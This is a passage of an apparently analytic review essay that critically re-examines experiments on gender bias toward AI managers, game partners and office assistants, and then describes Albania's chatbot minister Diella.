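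Among women, the table shows little sign that losing widened the gap between the male and female AIs' fairness ratings. Women who won rated the female AI 1.7 points below the male AI, and those who lost rated it 2.1 points below, a difference of only 0.4. With human managers, the gap was smaller among women who lost, the opposite of the prediction. Women who won rated the female manager 1.65 points below the male manager, and those who lost rated her only 0.6 points below.

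The men's ratings fit the theory much better. Men who won rated the female AI about half a point higher than the male AI, and men who lost rated it 1.5 points lower, a swing of 2 points. The swing for human managers was 1 point in the same direction. But the standard error for an interaction in groups this small is more than a point, so even the 2-point swing is not statistically significant. Chance could also explain the difference between the women's and men's results.

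### A penalty for women or an advantage for men

The unlabelled managers should help to show which label affects people's judgements. If a female label is a disadvantage, people should judge the female AI less favourably than the unlabelled one, and if a male label is an advantage, they should judge the male AI more favourably.

Among women who lost, fairness ratings dropped about as much for the unlabelled AI (−3.60) as for the female AI (−3.47), and the other ratings showed a similar pattern. Only the male AI had a small drop. These figures suggest that women were lenient towards the male AI more than they penalised the female AI. Among men, the unlabelled AI came out between the other two, which is consistent with some leniency towards the male AI and some penalty for the female AI.

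The women treated the unlabelled AI like the female one, not the male one, which fits poorly with the idea that people imagine a machine without a gender as male. The result also weakens the case for the advice at the end of the paper, where Cui and Yasseri urge policymakers to consider gender-neutral AI systems as a way of avoiding these biases. In their own experiment, women treated an AI with no gender no better than a female one.

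Cui and Yasseri explain the men's advantage by status. They argue that people presume men to be competent, so they blame circumstances when a man delivers bad news but blame the woman when a woman does. In the first version of the paper, they also suggested that a male AI benefits from both the authority of male leaders and the supposed objectivity of machines, but they left this out of the revised version. That idea is hard to reconcile with the results for the unlabelled AI, which should have seemed just as objective but got no visible benefit from it among women who lost.

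### The comparison with human managers

The paper's title assumes that people are biased against female human managers and presents the AI result as an extension of that bias. Other research, including Abel's experiment, gives good grounds for the assumption, but the evidence from the human managers in this experiment is weak. Among losers, women rated the female human manager 0.6 points lower on fairness than the male one, and men rated her 1.1 points lower. Neither gap is as large as twice its likely standard error, and the same is true of the gaps in the other three ratings.

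The results also do not establish that being an AI makes things worse for a female manager. Women who lost rated the female AI lower than the female human on every scale. Men who lost rated the two almost equally, with the human slightly lower on competence (−2.81, against −2.71 for the AI) and willingness to work with a similar manager (−3.05 against −2.87). Cui and Yasseri describe a compounded disadvantage, in which doubts about AI add to doubts about women, but the men's ratings show hardly any such effect.

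They also report that women who lost were harsher on female managers than men were, and suggest that women may penalise their own group for disappointing them. In the simple averages, women lowered their fairness ratings of female human managers more than men did. But in the regressions, which account for how much work people thought they had done, the estimates for female humans are lower among men on all four ratings. The women's and men's figures also have different baselines, so comparing them can't show which group was harsher.

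### What participants knew about the study

The instructions in this experiment said that an AI's gender reflected training data from people of the same gender. Participants who believed this had a reason to think the female AI made decisions as women do, and to apply their beliefs about women to it. People may be much less inclined to do that with an ordinary product that merely has a woman's name. But the same explanation applied to the male AI, so it can't by itself account for a gap between the two.

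The opening survey could also have affected the results. Cui and Yasseri asked people to rate male, female, human and AI managers before they met one, which made the purpose of the study easier to guess. Participants who guessed it might have avoided marking a female manager down, which would hide some of the bias. Others might have judged their manager with gender in mind only because the survey had brought it up. An experiment that left out the opening survey for a random half of its participants could measure its effect.

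## A larger follow-up with written descriptions and faces

The experiment by Cui and Yasseri was too small to settle whether people resent a refusal more when it comes from a female AI. In February 2026, Han and colleagues, including Cui and Yasseri, published a follow-up with 2,505 participants in two experiments. They preregistered both, publicly recording their plans in advance. Based on the lack-of-fit model, they expected signs of competence to soften people's reactions to a refusal, and to help female managers most. They found no penalty against female managers, and in the second experiment feminine-looking managers did slightly better.

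As before, participants solved the robber puzzle in teams of three and a random draw decided who got the bonus, but this time every manager was an AI.

### A sentence about the manager

In the first experiment, 1,157 people read one sentence about their manager before they learned who had won. The sentence called the manager "she", "he" or just "the manager", and this was the only hint of gender. Half of the sentences described a competent manager who solves problems well, takes the initiative and argues assertively for ideas when others oppose them. The rest described a manager who sometimes struggles with complex problems, tends to give in and prefers guidance.

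These descriptions mix ability with assertiveness, which makes them awkward for testing bias against a female manager. Proof of ability should reduce any bias against her, but assertiveness may increase it because it goes against the stereotype of women, so the two effects could cancel out.

After the award, participants gave the same four ratings as in the first study and two new ones, for the manager's suitability as a leader and as a teammate.

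### How much each factor mattered

Han and colleagues report the size of each effect as partial eta-squared. Participants' ratings vary, and an analysis of variance splits that variation into a part attributed to each factor, such as winning or losing, and a leftover part attributed to none. Partial eta-squared is a factor's part divided by the sum of that part and the leftover. If winning or losing accounts for 5 units of variation and 95 are left over, partial eta-squared is 5/100, or .05.

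It can also be worked out from F, the statistic that the analysis uses to test for significance:

partial eta-squared = (F × df₁) / (F × df₁ + df₂)

Here df₁ is the number of groups compared minus one, and df₂ is roughly the number of participants. For the effect of the award on fairness ratings, F was 55.51, df₁ was 1 and df₂ was 1,143, which gives 55.51 / 1,198.51, or .046. Even this small number means that winners rated their manager's fairness almost half a standard deviation higher than losers did.

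The award had by far the largest effect on all six ratings, with effect sizes from .046 to .075. The description of the manager's competence had a smaller effect on four of them, from .006 for perceived competence to .014 for leadership, and no significant effect on fairness or trust. The manager's gender had no significant effect on any rating, alone or in combination with the other factors.

Competence seemed to matter more to people who had lost. Among the 777 losers, managers described as competent scored higher on all six ratings, by about 0.2 to 0.3 standard deviations. Among the 378 winners, they scored significantly higher only on leadership. Han and colleagues conclude that a reputation for competence softens people's reactions to bad news but does little to improve their reactions to good news. They may be right, but a real effect was easier to miss among the winners because there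 were about half as many. The interaction between competence and outcome, which tests this difference directly, was not significant.

The cushioning is also a concern because all the choices were random. The "competent" managers chose no better than the others, but one flattering sentence made their decisions look fairer to the people who lost by them.

### The missing penalty

The result for gender is hard to reconcile with the first study, in which losers of both sexes rated the female AI at least 1.5 points less fair than the male AI. In the follow-up, about 260 people lost under each of the labels "she", "he" and "the manager". If their ratings varied about as much as those in the first study, the fairness gap between the female and male AI was no more than a tenth of a point, with a margin of error of about half a point. Han and colleagues did not analyse women and men separately, but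 combining them is very unlikely to have hidden a gap that ran in the same direction for both.

The most likely explanation is that chance exaggerated the gap in the first study. But the two studies also conveyed gender differently. Cui and Yasseri told participants that a female AI had learned only from groups of women, and displayed the manager's gender again while participants waited for the decision. Han and colleagues used a pronoun in a single sentence, which is much easier to overlook. They asked participants to recall the manager's gender but don't report how many got it right, and their analysis includes 1,155 of the 1,157 people they recruited. If many missed the pronoun, the experiment would be weak evidence of how people treat an AI they think of as female.

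The description could also have displaced the stereotype by giving participants specific information about the manager's ability, as the lack-of-fit model would predict. A group given a pronoun but no description would have shown whether the descriptions removed a bias or there was none to begin with.

### Building a face from noise

In the second experiment, 1,348 people saw their manager's face and read no description. Han and colleagues made the faces by reverse correlation, a technique for turning people's choices among distorted pictures into an image of what they have in mind. It has four steps:

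1. A computer takes one base face and covers it with random visual noise, producing two slightly different versions.
2. A participant picks the version that better fits a target, such as a highly competent woman.
3. The participant does this many times, with new noise each time.
4. The computer averages all the pictures that participants picked.

Because the noise is random, most of it cancels out in the average, leaving the features that influenced people's choices. Suppose the target is a man, and people pick the picture with the darker jaw 55 times out of 100. The jaw in the averaged picture will be slightly darker than in the base face, even if nobody noticed they were choosing by the jaw.

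Dotsch and Todorov (2012), in *Reverse Correlating Social Face Perception*, tested the method by asking people which of two noisy faces looked more trustworthy, untrustworthy, dominant or submissive. A separate group of people saw the intended traits in the averaged pictures. The method can also reveal stereotypes that people would not admit to, because, as the LessWrong post *Reverse correlation* points out, it is hard to tell from a noisy picture exactly what one is voting for.

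For the follow-up, choices made by 152 people produced four faces: a more and a less competent woman, and a more and a less competent man. Han and colleagues then blended the male and female faces into two of ambiguous gender. A separate group of 226 people rated the faces.

| Face | Femininity | Competence | Warmth |
|---|---|---|---|
| More competent woman | 7.08 | 6.61 | 6.16 |
| More competent, ambiguous | 5.03 | 6.09 | 5.84 |
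| More competent man | 2.69 | 6.18 | 5.75 |
| Less competent woman | 7.50 | 5.74 | 6.39 |
| Less competent, ambiguous | 6.11 | 5.12 | 5.37 |
| Less competent man | 5.16 | 4.28 | 4.73 |

The faces differed in the intended ways, but unevenly. The less competent man looked about as feminine as one of the ambiguous faces, and much less able and less warm than his female counterpart. The three less competent faces were also blurrier. Han and colleagues think this is because people share a clear idea of what a competent person looks like, so their choices agree more and the averaged face is smoother. A participant who disliked a less competent face could have been reacting to the blur.

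### A small advantage for feminine faces

The award again had the largest effect, with effect sizes from .059 to .084 across the six ratings. This time gender also had a significant effect on two of them, trust (.006) and competence (.009). Participants rated feminine-looking managers as more trustworthy and more competent than masculine-looking ones, the opposite of the bias that Han and colleagues had set out to reduce. Ratings of managers with ambiguous faces fell in between and did not differ significantly from either. How competent the face was meant to look had hardly any effect and was significant only for perceived competence (.003).

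The effects of gender are close to the smallest that the experiment could reliably detect. For a comparison of three genders, a standard power calculation gives the experiment an 80% chance of detecting a real effect with a partial eta-squared of about .007, which is between the effect on trust and the effect on competence. Han and colleagues calculated 80% power for effects of f = .112, equivalent to a partial eta-squared of about .012. Both gender effects are below that threshold, but it applies to a test of all twelve groups at once.

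As in the first study, significant effects this close to the limit are probably exaggerated. Testing six ratings also makes it more likely that at least one result is significant by chance. One common correction divides the usual cut-off of .05 by the number of tests, which gives about .008. The competence result (p = .002) meets this stricter cut-off, but the trust result (p = .016) does not.

The next table gives partial eta-squared for the manager's gender among winners and losers in each experiment. Asterisks mark significant effects.

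| Rating | Text, won | Text, lost | Face, won | Face, lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness | .012 | .000 | .014 | .000 |
| Competence | .010 | .001 | .020* | .006 |
| Leadership | .005 | .002 | .008 | .002 |
| Trust | .006 | .001 | .021* | .001 |
| Teammate | .001 | .002 | .003 | .000 |
| Willingness | .006 | .001 | .008 | .001 |

Han and colleagues report that the feminine advantage appeared mainly when the manager awarded the bonus and had a competent-looking face. The evidence for both conditions is weak. None of the interactions was significant, and in winners' ratings of competence, the feminine advantage was almost the same for both types of face (F = 0.002 for the interaction between gender and type of face). Among losers, the effect of gender on competence ratings narrowly missed significance (p = .056), although Han and colleagues state in the text that every p-value for losers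 was above .22.

The effect on losers' fairness ratings was practically zero in both experiments, which had about 1,700 losers in total. The first study's clearest result was on this same rating.

### Perceived gender was not random

The analysis of the faces has a more basic weakness, which is that Han and colleagues compared participants by how they rated the manager's appearance rather than by which face they had seen. After the award, each participant rated how feminine and how masculine the manager looked. The researchers counted the manager as feminine if the femininity rating was higher, masculine if the masculinity rating was higher, and ambiguous if the two were equal.

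They did this because people disagreed about the faces. Some saw the "male" face as rather feminine, and some saw the "female" face as rather masculine. If stereotypes depend on what a person sees, the person's own impression is the relevant one.

But the computer randomly assigned only the faces, not people's impressions of them. Someone who has just won a bonus may feel warmly towards the manager and, because people associate warmth with women, remember the face as more feminine. Perceived femininity would then be linked with trust among winners even if a feminine face did not increase trust. People who see a blurry face as feminine may also differ from people who don't, for instance in age or in how generously they rate everything.

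Comparing participants by the face they saw would restore the random assignment. The paper does not report that comparison, but the data are public, so others could make it.

Even a clear result from that comparison might come from the particular faces rather than gender. Raters who knew nothing about any bonus gave the two female faces an average of 6.2 for competence and the two male faces 5.2. With so few faces, one unappealing picture can look like an effect of masculinity. The wording of the competence question makes this more likely, because participants in the face experiment judged how competent the manager "appears" with the picture in front of them, while those in the text experiment judged how competent the manager's evaluation was.

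### Text versus face

Han and colleagues explain their two results by how the manager was presented. They argue that a written description leads people to weigh what they know about the manager's ability. In their account, a face triggers the quick judgments people make about one another, including gender stereotypes, and these crowd out information about competence.

Borau's distinction between gendered and sexed cues, in *Deception, Discrimination, and Objectification*, could support this. Gendered cues, such as names, pronouns and hairstyles, signal a social role, while sexed cues, such as faces, bodies and voices, suggest a male or female body. A woman's face may therefore make a machine seem female in a way that the pronoun "she" does not.

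However, the experiments don't test the explanation. Each recruited its own participants, so nobody was randomly assigned to text or a face, and Han and colleagues did not test whether the effect of gender differed between text and faces. Among winners, gender's effect on competence ratings was .010 with text and .020 with faces, and only the second was significant. A difference of that size is weak evidence that faces work differently. The second experiment gave no real information about competence, so the faces could not have distracted from it. It is also sensible to pay little attention to whether a manager merely looks capable. A better experiment would give everyone the same description and also show a face to a random half.

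Trinity College Dublin's *Humans bring gender bias to their interactions with AI* (2025) describes another experiment in which words alone, in this case labels, changed how 402 people treated an AI partner.

An AI's apparent gender does not always affect how people respond to it. In *The Sound of Persuasion*, 4,300 people had phone conversations with AI agents that tried to change their minds about a political topic. All the agents used the same prompt, and each had a randomly chosen male or female voice. Overall, male and female voices were equally persuasive. But female voices were less persuasive when they took positions that clash with stereotypes of women, while male voices had no similar disadvantage when they took positions that clash with stereotypes of men. Since the voices were equally persuasive overall, the disadvantage for female voices must have been small, confined to a minority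 of conversations, or offset by an advantage elsewhere.

That pattern fits role congruity theory and suggests that what the AI does may matter as much as whether it has a face. Han and colleagues cite research on self-driving cars in which the usual preference for male-coded machines reversed, because people value cautious driving and associate caution with women. But their own text experiment included a one-sentence description of a "she" who argued assertively against opposition, and participants did not rate her lower for it, even though this behavior strongly contradicts the female stereotype.

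The only claim about AI managers that the two papers firmly support is that people rate them better after winning than after losing. On gender, the text experiment is the most informative of the three because it was large and assigned gender at random. It makes a big penalty unlikely for an AI manager identified as female only by its pronouns. A penalty could still exist where people have a stronger reason to believe that the AI thinks like a woman, as they did in the first study. The advantage for feminine faces needs a new experiment with more faces before anyone relies on it.

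### Neutral designs and user choice

Han and colleagues suggest that designers could reduce bias by making an AI gender-neutral or by letting users choose its gender, but they found little evidence that neutrality helps. In the text experiment, the manager without a gender did no better or worse than the others. A gender-ambiguous face also did not differ significantly from a feminine or a masculine one.

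People seem to prefer voices that are clearly male or female. *Gender-Ambiguous Voices and Social Disfluency* (2024) reports five preregistered studies with 3,684 adults, who rated products less favourably when the narrator's voice was ambiguous. The ambiguous voices made listeners uneasy, apparently because they were unfamiliar, so the reaction may fade as such voices become common. Stanford Graduate School of Business describes research by Martin and Mason in which people said they would be less likely to buy a genderless voice assistant than a male or female one. Companies that sell assistants therefore have a commercial reason to give them a gender. An employer that installs an AI manager has less reason to do so, because its workers are not customers, but it might still prefer a manager that doesn't make them uneasy.

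The case for user choice rests on a 2025 study by Claudy and colleagues. As Han and colleagues describe it, letting people choose an AI's gender can prompt them to correct for stereotypes. Women in particular chose agents that went against the stereotype in male-dominated fields. This is encouraging, but someone could choose a female AI on principle and still resent it when it refuses them a bonus. Workers also seldom choose their boss, and it would be strange for each worker to set the gender of a manager who has authority over them.

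Letting users choose between a male and a female voice can itself draw attention to gender. *Behavioral Assurance for Socially Deployed AI Agents* (2026) describes an AI facilitator for live and online events, which its designers had given a male voice. Adding the option of a female voice and changing nothing else would have made the choice about which gender users preferred in that role, and risked "a referendum on gender". The designers proposed a second character with its own personality, so that users could choose based on something other than gender.

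That solution also has a problem, because making the female character warmer and more deferential builds the stereotype into its behaviour. It may make the character less reliable too. *Behavioral Assurance for Socially Deployed AI Agents* cites research which found that training a model to be warm can make it less accurate and more likely to tell people what they want to hear. If that happened, users who trusted the female character less would be responding to a real difference in quality that the designers had created.

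## Gendered AI partners and assistants: cooperation and pay

An AI manager has power over the people who judge it, but in two other experiments the AI was a participant's equal in a game or their assistant in an office. Participants could make money by treating it badly. If gender bias is mainly a reaction to women in authority, it should be weaker in these settings. Participants still treated male and female AIs differently, but the female AI fared better in one experiment and worse in the other.

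### Playing against a labelled partner

Bazazi, Karpus and Yasseri (2025), in *AI's assigned gender affects human-AI cooperation*, had 402 people in the United Kingdom play the Prisoner's Dilemma. In this game, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate ("go team") or defect ("go solo"). Each player gains by defecting, but both lose if both defect. The researchers converted participants' points into a bonus averaging £3.91.

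| | Partner goes team | Partner goes solo |
|---|---|---|
| **You go team** | 70 points each | Under 30 for you, 100 for your partner |
| **You go solo** | 100 for you, under 30 for your partner | 30 points each |

(A player who cooperates with a defector always gets the lowest score in a Prisoner's Dilemma, which here means less than 30.)

Each participant played ten rounds, each with a different partner, so nobody could retaliate or earn a reputation. In the first two rounds, the screen described the partner only as a human or a bot. The other eight rounds, in random order, covered every combination of human or AI with four gender labels: male, female, non-binary, and "does not identify with a gender".

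None of the partners was real. A computer picked each partner's move at random, so partners with different labels behaved the same on average.

When the screen shows a female AI, a participant who expects it to go team would expect to earn 70 points by going team and 100 by going solo. If she expects it to go solo, she would expect to earn under 30 by going team and 30 by going solo. Going solo earns more points in both cases, so two selfish players end up with 30 points each when they could have had 70.

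Now suppose she predicts that the AI will go team and goes solo herself. She gets 100 points if the computer picks "go team" and only 30 if it picks "go solo". Bazazi and colleagues count her choice as exploitation either way, because they classify choices by what the participant expected.

### Exploitation and distrust

A participant who goes solo might be greedy or might fear that the partner will go solo too. To separate these motives, the researchers asked participants to predict their partner's move in every round. Going solo is exploitation if the participant expects the partner to cooperate. If the participant expects the partner to go solo too, the researchers call it mutual defection and treat it mostly as a sign of distrust.

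The measure of distrust is the less reliable of the two. A purely selfish player would also go solo against a partner they expected to defect. Participants could excuse a selfish choice by claiming they expected their partner to defect, and the researchers describe no reward for accurate predictions.

The next table shows how participants treated male and female partners. The cooperation rates come from the published paper. The other two columns combine those rates with supplementary tables from an earlier version, *AI's assigned gender affects human-AI cooperation* (Bazazi, Karpus and Yasseri, 2024).

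| Partner | Cooperated | Exploited | Distrusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Female human | 62% | 16% | 22% |
| Female AI | 55% | 24% | 21% |
| Male human | 39% | 7% | 54% |
| Male AI | 40% | 15% | 45% |

Participants cooperated with 52.5% of non-binary humans and 47.5% of non-binary AIs. For partners that did not identify with a gender, the rates were 49.0% for humans and 48.5% for AIs. Participants cooperated with AIs without a gender less often than with female AIs and more often than with male AIs.

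The 15-point cooperation gap between female and male AIs is more than four times its standard error, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. The gap for humans was larger, at 23 points, but chance could explain the difference between the two gaps.

The paper's summary states that participants exploited female-labelled AIs more than women, and distrusted male-labelled AIs more than men. The first claim is right but omits that participants also exploited male AIs more than men. The increase was about eight percentage points for both genders, so there is no sign that the AI label increased exploitation more for female partners than for male ones. The second claim contradicts the researchers' own figures, in which 45% of participants distrusted the male AI and 54% distrusted the male human. *Humans bring gender bias to interactions with AI* (2025), a statement from LMU, Karpus's university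 in Munich, more cautiously describes the levels of distrust as comparable.

### Expecting women to cooperate

The published percentages, which combine human and AI partners, suggest that participants exploited female partners more often because they expected them to cooperate more often, not because they were keener to take advantage of them. Participants expected cooperation from 73% of female partners and 40% of male ones. When they expected cooperation, they defected 28% of the time with both female and male partners. When they expected a partner to defect, they cooperated anyway 21% of the time with female partners and 18% with male ones.

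The gender label changed what people expected much more than how they acted on it. Female partners were exploited more often because more people expected them to cooperate and so had an opportunity to exploit them. However, the comparison among people who expected cooperation isn't randomised. People who expect a man to cooperate may be unusually trusting, and if they are also unusually kind, people could be more willing to exploit women even though the percentages are equal.

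Across all ten rounds, participants who expected their partner to cooperate exploited 33% of AIs and 25% of humans. They seem to have been somewhat more willing to exploit an AI, as in earlier research that Bazazi and colleagues cite.

Bazazi and colleagues consider the participants' expectations justified because women tend to cooperate more than men. Participants were right about the direction of the difference but greatly overestimated its size. In this experiment, women cooperated with human partners 53% of the time and men 48%, a gap of five points, while participants expected a gap of 33 points between female and male partners.

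Participants had even less reason to expect bots to differ by gender. The instructions said that the bots had learned by watching humans and playing one another, and had then identified as a gender based on that experience. A participant who believed this might have expected a "female" bot to play as women do, but it is a weak reason for such a strong expectation.

Female participants favored female partners over male ones more than male participants did, but this difference was statistically significant only when the partners were human. With human partners, female participants cooperated with 69% of women and 38% of men, while male participants cooperated with 54% and 40%. With AI partners, female participants cooperated with 61% of female AIs and 44% of male AIs, while male participants cooperated with 48% and 36%.

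### How far to trust the game

Many of the p-values in the paper come from a simulation that tests whether participants' choices depend on their predictions, not whether gender has an effect. Bazazi and colleagues shuffled the choices and predictions 100 times to break any link between them, then compared the real counts with the shuffled ones. It would be surprising if people's choices didn't depend on their predictions.

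The simulation also makes trivial differences look significant. Participants exploited partners without a gender 151 times, compared with an average of 153 in the shuffled data. The shuffled counts typically varied by about 7, so a difference of 2 is ordinary, but the test gives it a p-value of .0013. The p-value depends on how precisely the 100 simulations estimate their average, so running more of them would make almost any difference significant. The gender gaps in the table don't depend on this method, and simple comparisons of the percentages support them.

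The researchers also suggest that gender labels may have made the AIs seem more human. This would explain why participants cooperated with AIs almost as often as with humans (47.8% against 50.7%), when earlier studies had found a clear preference for humans. They acknowledge that this needs testing, and their own data don't support it. Subtracting the eight labelled rounds from the preprint's totals shows that in the two rounds without gender labels, 56% of participants cooperated with the bot and 56% with the human. Participants evidently didn't need a gender label to cooperate with a bot as often as with a human, although the unlabelled rounds always came first, when people may have been more generous.

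A more serious concern is how prominent the labels were. Participants saw eight partners in quick succession who differed only in gender and in being human or AI, so they had little else to base a decision on. Someone who uses a single assistant for months knows much more about it, and its gender may matter less. The game is good evidence that people can apply gender stereotypes to an AI, but they probably do so less in daily life than in the game.

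### Johan and Johanna

*There's Even a Pay Gap Between Male and Female AI Agents* (Landymore, 2026) describes a study of AI in a subordinate role, led from the University of Limerick in Ireland. The 189 participants did office tasks in virtual reality with AI assistants, then divided real money between themselves and the assistant. The assistant took three forms: an ordinary chatbot, a desk robot with no face or movement, and a human-like figure sitting beside the participant. The human-like figure was either a man called Johan or a woman called Johanna. All versions ran on the same language model.

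An earlier study with the same characters, *When AI gets Personal* (van Zelderen, Wu and colleagues, 2025), found that workers reacted to the assistants with a mixture of connection, amusement and frustration, and that some came away feeling worthless. The participants were white-collar workers in Switzerland, according to Cambridge Judge Business School's *Humanlike AI in the workplace* (2025). They tended to turn towards Johan or Johanna when speaking, greet them and say "please" and "thank you". With the desk robot, most stared at the screen and gave curt orders. One participant felt that Johanna was "in the same boat" because she was the same height and also worked at a computer. Others found the human-like figures unsettling.

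These reactions suggest that people treated Johan and Johanna at least partly as colleagues. That makes the virtual office a better test than asking people about imaginary assistants. NEOMA's *Embedding AI in the workplace* (2026) describes a study of AI teammates and gender stereotypes in which participants never interacted with the AIs, and notes that their answers may not reflect real working experience.

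*Female AI agents would get paid less than male ones, study finds* (Tilo, 2026) reports that participants in the pay study gave Johanna 10.25% less than Johan. Both women and men paid her less. Participants showed no significant difference in how much they trusted the two assistants or how much credit they gave them for the work. Euronews' *Female AI agents would get paid 10% less than male ones* (2026) is therefore misleading when it reports that people tend to trust male-presenting AIs more. Participants paid both Johan and Johanna significantly more than the desk robot, so a human appearance raised pay for both genders.

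### How large the pay gap is

The 10.25% figure must refer to the whole pot rather than to Johan's pay, apart from a small rounding difference. Loupia (2026), in *Une IA présentée comme une femme reçoit 10 % d’argent en moins*, reports that participants had 4 Swiss francs to divide and gave Johanna an average of 42 centimes less than Johan. If 42 centimes were 10.25% of Johan's pay, Johan would have received 4.10 francs, which is more than there was to share.

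The gap is larger as a share of Johan's pay. Johanna received 21% less than Johan if he received 2 francs on average, and 14% less if he received 3 francs. Tilo compares the result with the global gender pay gap of about 18%, but that figure is a share of men's earnings, so the two numbers are not comparable.

Loupia reports that 93 people worked with Johan and 96 with Johanna, which is the full sample of 189. Apparently, then, everyone worked with one of the two, and the same people also used the chatbot and the robot.

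With groups of this size, the direction of the gap is fairly well supported, but its size could be much smaller or larger than reported. Tilo quotes the researchers as calling the gap significant but gives no margin of error. If a gap of 42 centimes is significant, its standard error is at most about 21 centimes. At that maximum, the plausible range would be from almost nothing to 84 centimes. If individual payments typically varied by about one franc, the range would be roughly 13 to 71 centimes.

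It is less certain that gender caused the gap. Participants also saw Johanna as less human-like than Johan, and they paid human-like assistants more than the robot, so they might have paid her less because something about her face, voice or movements seemed artificial. Bazazi and colleagues cite research in which people found female bots more human-like than male ones, so Johanna's low rating may be specific to this character. But people may also have seen her as less human because she was female, in which case the rating is part of the bias. Researchers can't tell these explanations apart with only one character of each gender. Testing several of each, with different faces and voices, would help.

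### Why participants denied it

In interviews, participants denied that the assistant's appearance had swayed them. Tilo reports that they expressed no preference for a male or female AI and spoke in favour of fairness, but their payments varied with the assistant's gender and how human it looked. People who used Nass and colleagues' talking computers had similarly denied holding gender stereotypes.

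They could still have been honest. If each participant worked with either Johan or Johanna, nobody could have paid one less than the other. A woman who gave Johanna 1.60 francs could not know that she would have given Johan 2 francs. The bias is visible only when the two groups' averages are compared, so a participant could look back on the session and find nothing unfair in it. Johanna's lower average could also come from a minority who paid her much less, while the majority ignored her gender.

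### What paying a machine measures

An AI has no use for 2 francs, so it isn't obvious why participants gave it money. They could have kept the whole pot without leaving anyone poorer, though perhaps they imagined that the AI would lose out.

Participants may have treated the payment as a wage that reflected how much the assistant had contributed. The results for credit count against this explanation of the gender gap in pay. If participants had thought that Johanna did less of the work, they should have given her less credit as well as less money, but credit did not differ significantly.

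The payment may have been closer to a tip. People often tip out of politeness or because they would feel mean if they didn't, and in the earlier study, participants were politer to human-like assistants than to the robot. If so, people paid Johanna less because they felt slightly less obliged to be generous to her. Participants may also have given money because they thought the researchers wanted them to share it, but that motive should have applied equally to Johan.

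Under either interpretation, the payment is not much like a salary. Employers set salaries by bargaining, comparing jobs and considering the risk that people will leave, whereas an AI assistant neither bargains nor leaves. The study is better evidence about generosity towards a machine than about how a company would value the machine's work. Generosity may still matter if the habit carries over to human colleagues. Mary Hausfeld, one of the researchers, warns that badly chosen designs could "inadvertently reproduce existing inequalities". The experiment did not track how participants later behaved at work, so it can't show whether the habit carries over.

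### Equals, assistants and managers

The studies use different scales, so to make them roughly comparable, the table shows how the female AI fared relative to the male one in standard deviations, which measure how much people typically vary. The figures are approximate, and the one for pay is the smallest gap that would normally be statistically significant with groups of this size.

| Experiment | AI's role | Measure | Female compared with male AI |
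|---|---|---|---|
| Bazazi and colleagues | Equal | Cooperation | 0.3 higher |
| Bazazi and colleagues | Equal | Exploitation | 0.2 higher |
| Limerick researchers | Assistant | Pay | At least 0.3 lower |
| Cui and Yasseri | Manager | Fairness after a refusal | 0.6 to 0.8 lower |
| Han and colleagues, text | Manager | Fairness after a refusal | About 0 |
| Han and colleagues, faces | Manager | Trust and competence | About 0.2 higher |

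Role congruity theory predicts that a female AI should do worst as a manager and best as an assistant, a role that fits the female stereotype. A manager did receive the largest penalty, but this was in the experiment with the smallest groups, and the much larger text experiment found no penalty. The assistant also received a penalty, which the theory gives little reason to expect. The theory fits people's opinions better than their decisions about money, since they rated Johanna as no less trustworthy than Johan.

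The decision people face may matter more than the AI's rank. In the game, participants gained from working with a partner they could rely on, and they expected a female partner to be reliable. A female bot would therefore have earned more points than a male one, whichever move it made. In the office, participants gained only by keeping money for themselves. If people expect women to be agreeable, they may be more willing both to cooperate with a female AI and to short-change it. That would explain both results, but the explanation was made after the fact, and the doubts about Johanna's appearance apply to it too.

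None of these experiments varied the AI's rank while keeping everything else the same. They differ in the task, the country, the strength of the gender cues and what participants stood to gain. A proper test would randomly assign participants to meet the same male or female AI as a boss, a partner or an assistant, then have them all divide the same sum of money with it. If rank affects gender bias, the gap between what people give the male and female AI should differ across the three roles.

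## Diella, the Albanian AI minister presented as a woman

In September 2025 the Albanian government gave the title of minister to Diella, a chatbot already in use as an online assistant. Diella kept its woman's name, face and voice. The promotion is a poor experiment on how an AI's rank affects people's judgments of it, because it happened only once and the chatbot's work hardly changed.

### From online assistant to minister

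The chatbot's name, Diella, is the feminine form of the Albanian word for sun, according to AP News' *Albania's prime minister appoints an AI-generated 'minister' to tackle corruption* (2025). Albania's National Agency for Information Society (AKSHI) built the chatbot with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI (Pérez, *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción*, 2026). *AI steps into the Albanian government* (Pol, 2025) dates its launch on e-Albania, the state's public services portal, to 19 January 2025. The encyclopedia article *Diella (AI system)* describes a second version some months later, which added a voice and an animated woman in the traditional dress of Zadrima, a region in northern Albania. The face and voice are those of the Albanian actress Anila Bisha.

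On 11 September 2025 the prime minister, Edi Rama, presented his new cabinet and named Diella minister for public procurement, the awarding of government contracts to private companies. Tika, in *Albania's AI minister*, calls procurement the most corruption-prone area of Albanian government. Rama promised that public tenders would be "100% incorruptible" (Shehu, 2026, *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania*). Bisha was watching at home with her family and says that was how she learned a minister had her face.

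A week later the government played a three-minute speech by the avatar on two large screens in parliament. Opposition lawmakers disrupted the session and called the minister a stunt and a cover for corruption, as bne IntelliNews' *Albania’s AI minister ‘pregnant’ with 83 children, PM says* (2025) reports.

They also called the appointment unconstitutional. Albania's constitution opens ministerial posts to people eligible to sit in parliament, which means adult citizens. Tika also raises the practical objection that "you cannot impeach a machine," whereas a minister has to answer to parliament and can lose the job.

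Whoever wrote the avatar's speech replied that the constitution speaks of duties, accountability and service, and "doesn’t speak of chromosomes, of flesh or blood", as translated in Fortune (2025). This doesn't answer the practical objection, because a duty has little force if nobody faces consequences for neglecting it.

A decree of 19 September did more to answer this objection by stating that Rama himself "assumes responsibility for the establishment and functioning" of the virtual ministry. Kayser-Bril's *AI avatars have been in politics for a decade* quotes the decree and concludes that Diella is not really part of the government. If this is right, the decree settled who was accountable by conceding most of the opposition's case. Rama moved closer to the opposition's position in September 2026, when he told the United Nations General Assembly that no machine has democratic legitimacy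 and that every public decision must have a named person behind it whom people can call to account (Zëri, *Rama*, 2026).

### A pregnancy, an investigation and a lawsuit

In October 2025, Rama told a conference in Berlin that "Diella is pregnant and expecting 83 children", one for each lawmaker of the ruling party. He meant digital assistants. According to bne IntelliNews, he said they would take notes in parliament, brief lawmakers who had gone out for coffee and suggest whom to "counter-attack". They would have "their mother’s knowledge" of European Union law.

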